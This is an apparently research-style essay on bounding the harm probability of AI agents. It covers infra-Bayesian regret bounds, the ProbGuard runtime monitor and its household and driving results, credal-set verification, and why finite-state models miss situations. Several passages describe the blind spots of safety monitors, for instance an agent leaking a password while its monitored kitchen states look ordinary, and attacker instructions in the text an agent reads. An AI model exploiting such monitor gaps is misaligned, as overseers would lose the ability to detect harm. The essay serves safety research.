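Vanessa Kosoy, whose project under the programme has closed, has been developing a theory of learning called infra-Bayesianism with Alexander Appel since 2020. An ordinary Bayesian learner starts with a list of complete models of its environment, and the usual guarantees assume that one of them is true. That assumption is unrealistic when the world is far more complex than the learner. In infra-Bayesianism, each hypothesis is a set of possible environments, so it can predict some things and leave the rest open.

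Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) concerns the regret of such a learner, which is how far its results fall short of the best guarantee available to someone who already knew the true hypothesis. One kind of hypothesis in the paper is a robust MDP with very large sets. For each step and state, it specifies one recommended action and a single prediction about that action's outcome, written as a linear inequality. It allows any outcome after the other actions.

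For the delivery robot, such a hypothesis could recommend going slow and predict that

p(collision) + 0.2035 · p(disturbed) + 0.0629 · p(moving) ≤ 0.0629.

The coefficients are the robot's worst-case harm probabilities from each state. Together with the corresponding inequality for recovery, this inequality is enough to prove that always going slow has an upper harm probability of at most 6.29%, because the expected harm probability never rises from one step to the next. The inequality allows a direct collision with probability 6%, whereas the interval allows at most 1%. The interval MDP is one way to justify the inequality, but other evidence would also work. The uncertainty sets are (s,a)-rectangular, and nature is dynamic.

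A case with a single state shows how someone can learn from such hypotheses. Suppose a robot makes N trips and chooses route A or B each time. One hypothesis is that A causes harm with probability at most 1% on every trip, whatever has happened before. The other makes the same prediction about B. Neither predicts anything about the other route, and at least one of them is true. The robot follows this rule:

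1. Take route A and count the harmful trips.
2. If the count after n trips ever exceeds 0.01n + c, where c = √(N · ln(100) / 2), switch to B for good.

If the hypothesis about A is true, the robot switches with probability at most 1%. This follows from the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality, a version of Hoeffding's inequality that lets nature react to the past. If only the hypothesis about B is true, the harmful trips on A number at most 0.01n + c + 1 before the switch, and the same inequality limits those on B. In both cases, with probability at least 99%, the total is at most

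0.01N + 2c + 1.

For 10,000 trips this is 404, or 4.0% of trips, and for a million trips it is 1.3%. The limit approaches the 1% the robot could have guaranteed if it had known the right route. The robot may never find out which hypothesis is true, because it stays on A as long as A causes little harm.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the robust MDP papers of 2005 and connects this theory to them. But a regret bound is a different guarantee from an upper harm probability. The robot rejects a bad route only after a series of accidents, and even the first may be unacceptable.

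### Markov chains learned from an agent's steps

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor, originally called Pro2Guard, that predicts harm while an agent is running. They define states with yes-or-no statements taken from a safety rule. Suppose a household robot must not leave the kitchen for too long with the stove on. The statements are that the stove is on, that the robot is in the kitchen and that the time limit has passed. Each combination of answers is a state, so there are at most eight. The method works as follows:

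1. Record runs of the agent and translate each step into a state.
2. Estimate the transition probabilities from the counts, after adding one imaginary observation to every transition that experts consider possible.
3. During a new run, use PRISM to compute the probability that the robot never reaches an unsafe state from its current one.
4. If this probability is below a threshold θ, stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt.

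The agent and its surroundings form one Markov chain, with a point estimate for each transition probability. In one example, the robot turned on the stove in 31 of 184 cases, so the model uses a probability of 16.85%. A 95% Clopper-Pearson interval would run from about 12% to 23%.

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the language model:

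| Response | Threshold θ | Unsafe | Completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no monitor | | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest stopping rule reduced the unsafe rate by 38 percentage points, but it also reduced the completion rate by 49. Warnings were a better compromise, reducing the unsafe rate by 27 points and the completion rate by 12. However, an agent that receives warnings behaves differently from the agent in the recorded runs, so the learned chain no longer describes it exactly.

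They also applied the method to Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. With θ = 0.3, average warning times ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before a traffic violation or collision, and there were no false alarms in the safe test scenarios. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, required θ = 0.7, but at that threshold the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

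Wang and colleagues used 30 recorded runs for each household task and driving scenario. They calculate that estimating the household probabilities to within 0.1 with 95% confidence would take between 530 and 100,000 runs. Even then, a computed safety probability of 0.9 would guarantee a probability of only 0.8. The experiments therefore show that point estimates can produce useful warnings, but they do not bound the probability of harm.

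In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) compute worst-case bounds without a learned Markov model. They enforce security rules using detectors that sometimes fail, such as one that looks for personal information. Suppose private data leaks only if two detectors both miss it, and each misses 10% of cases. The probability of a leak is 1% if the failures are independent, but 10% if they always coincide. The method allows for every possible correlation between failures, so its bound is the upper probability over a credal set. On benchmarks for agents that use a command line and other tools, it balanced security and usefulness better than earlier methods. None of these experiments uses an interval or robust MDP to bound the probability of harm from an open-ended agent.

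### The missing states

*AgentAssay* (2026), which presents a method for testing agents, gives the main objection to such a model. PRISM needs an explicit list of states, but an agent that works with natural language has effectively infinitely many. AgentAssay therefore uses statistical tests of sampled runs.

Describing situations with yes-or-no statements makes the list of states finite, but it puts different situations into the same state. Suppose a household robot leaves the kitchen with the stove on in 5% of ordinary cases and in 90% of cases when the doorbell rings. If the doorbell rings in a tenth of the recorded cases, the average is 13.5%. With enough data, the confidence interval shrinks around 13.5% and excludes both 5% and 90%. In a home where the doorbell rings constantly, the robot leaves the stove on far more often than any model in the set predicts.

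In a continuous system, engineers avoid this error by bounding the transition probabilities over every point in a cell. For a language-model agent, the bound would have to cover every text it might read, including instructions from an attacker. Unless something outside the language model restricts its actions, the only safe interval may be from 0 to 1.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is true, but different approaches need different assumptions. Testing whole runs assumes that the agent will behave in use as it did in the tests, but it does not require a list of states. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. But a bound on harm has to cover every course the agent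 might take, while a successful plan requires predicting only the events it brings about.

### Ways to cover what the model omits

**Narrow tasks.** In the thesis, Dalrymple looks for early applications that scientists already understand well and can predict in principle, such as supply chains. A narrow task can also remove the need to model the language model. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) mentions systems that treat the language model as a source of arbitrary choices within a predefined model. If a language model could only choose the delivery robot's speed, the harm probability would be at most 7.23% whatever text it read, because that bound holds for every policy. This avoids the doorbell problem, and a new version of the language model does not change the bound. Restricting the task is the strongest reply, but it depends on software that actually limits the agent to the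 listed actions. For an agent that can run any command on a computer, the worst policy may cause harm with certainty.

Engineers can add a state to the model for everything they have not thought of and count reaching it as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a run of 200 steps, ε must be at most about 1 in 20,000 to add no more than one percentage point to the bound on the probability of harm. To support this with 95% confidence, engineers need 299 independent runs with no unlisted events. They would need just as many harmless runs to show directly that at most 1% of runs cause harm, so the model does not reduce the testing needed here. If an open-ended agent meets something new in 5% of its steps, the bound after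 200 steps is practically 100%.

**Monitoring.** Dalrymple and colleagues suggest watching for signs that the world model is wrong and switching to a trustworthy backup system when they appear. This can considerably reduce how much a catch-all state adds to the bound on the probability of harm. Suppose each of 200 steps has a 0.1% chance of an event outside the model. About 18% of runs then contain such an event, but if the backup system prevents harm in nine out of ten of those runs, the bound rises by only 1.8 percentage points. The engineers need evidence for the nine-in-ten figure, and the monitor has to detect the event in time. It cannot detect harm that leaves no trace in the model's states. For example, if an agent sends someone's password to a stranger while cooking, the sequence of kitchen states is still ordinary.

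**Revising the set.** *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that improve a model and its abstraction as they act, and correct deviations from the specification. In the household example, engineers who notice the effect of the doorbell could add it to the list of statements. Each added statement can double the number of states, so 20 statements allow about a million. Each new state also starts with little data. If the doorbell rang in three recorded cases and the robot left every time, the 95% interval for leaving runs from 29% to 100%. If the engineers added the state because those three cases looked alarming, they need fresh data for the 95% confidence level to apply. The revised bound can protect later runs, but the earlier runs relied on a wrong bound.
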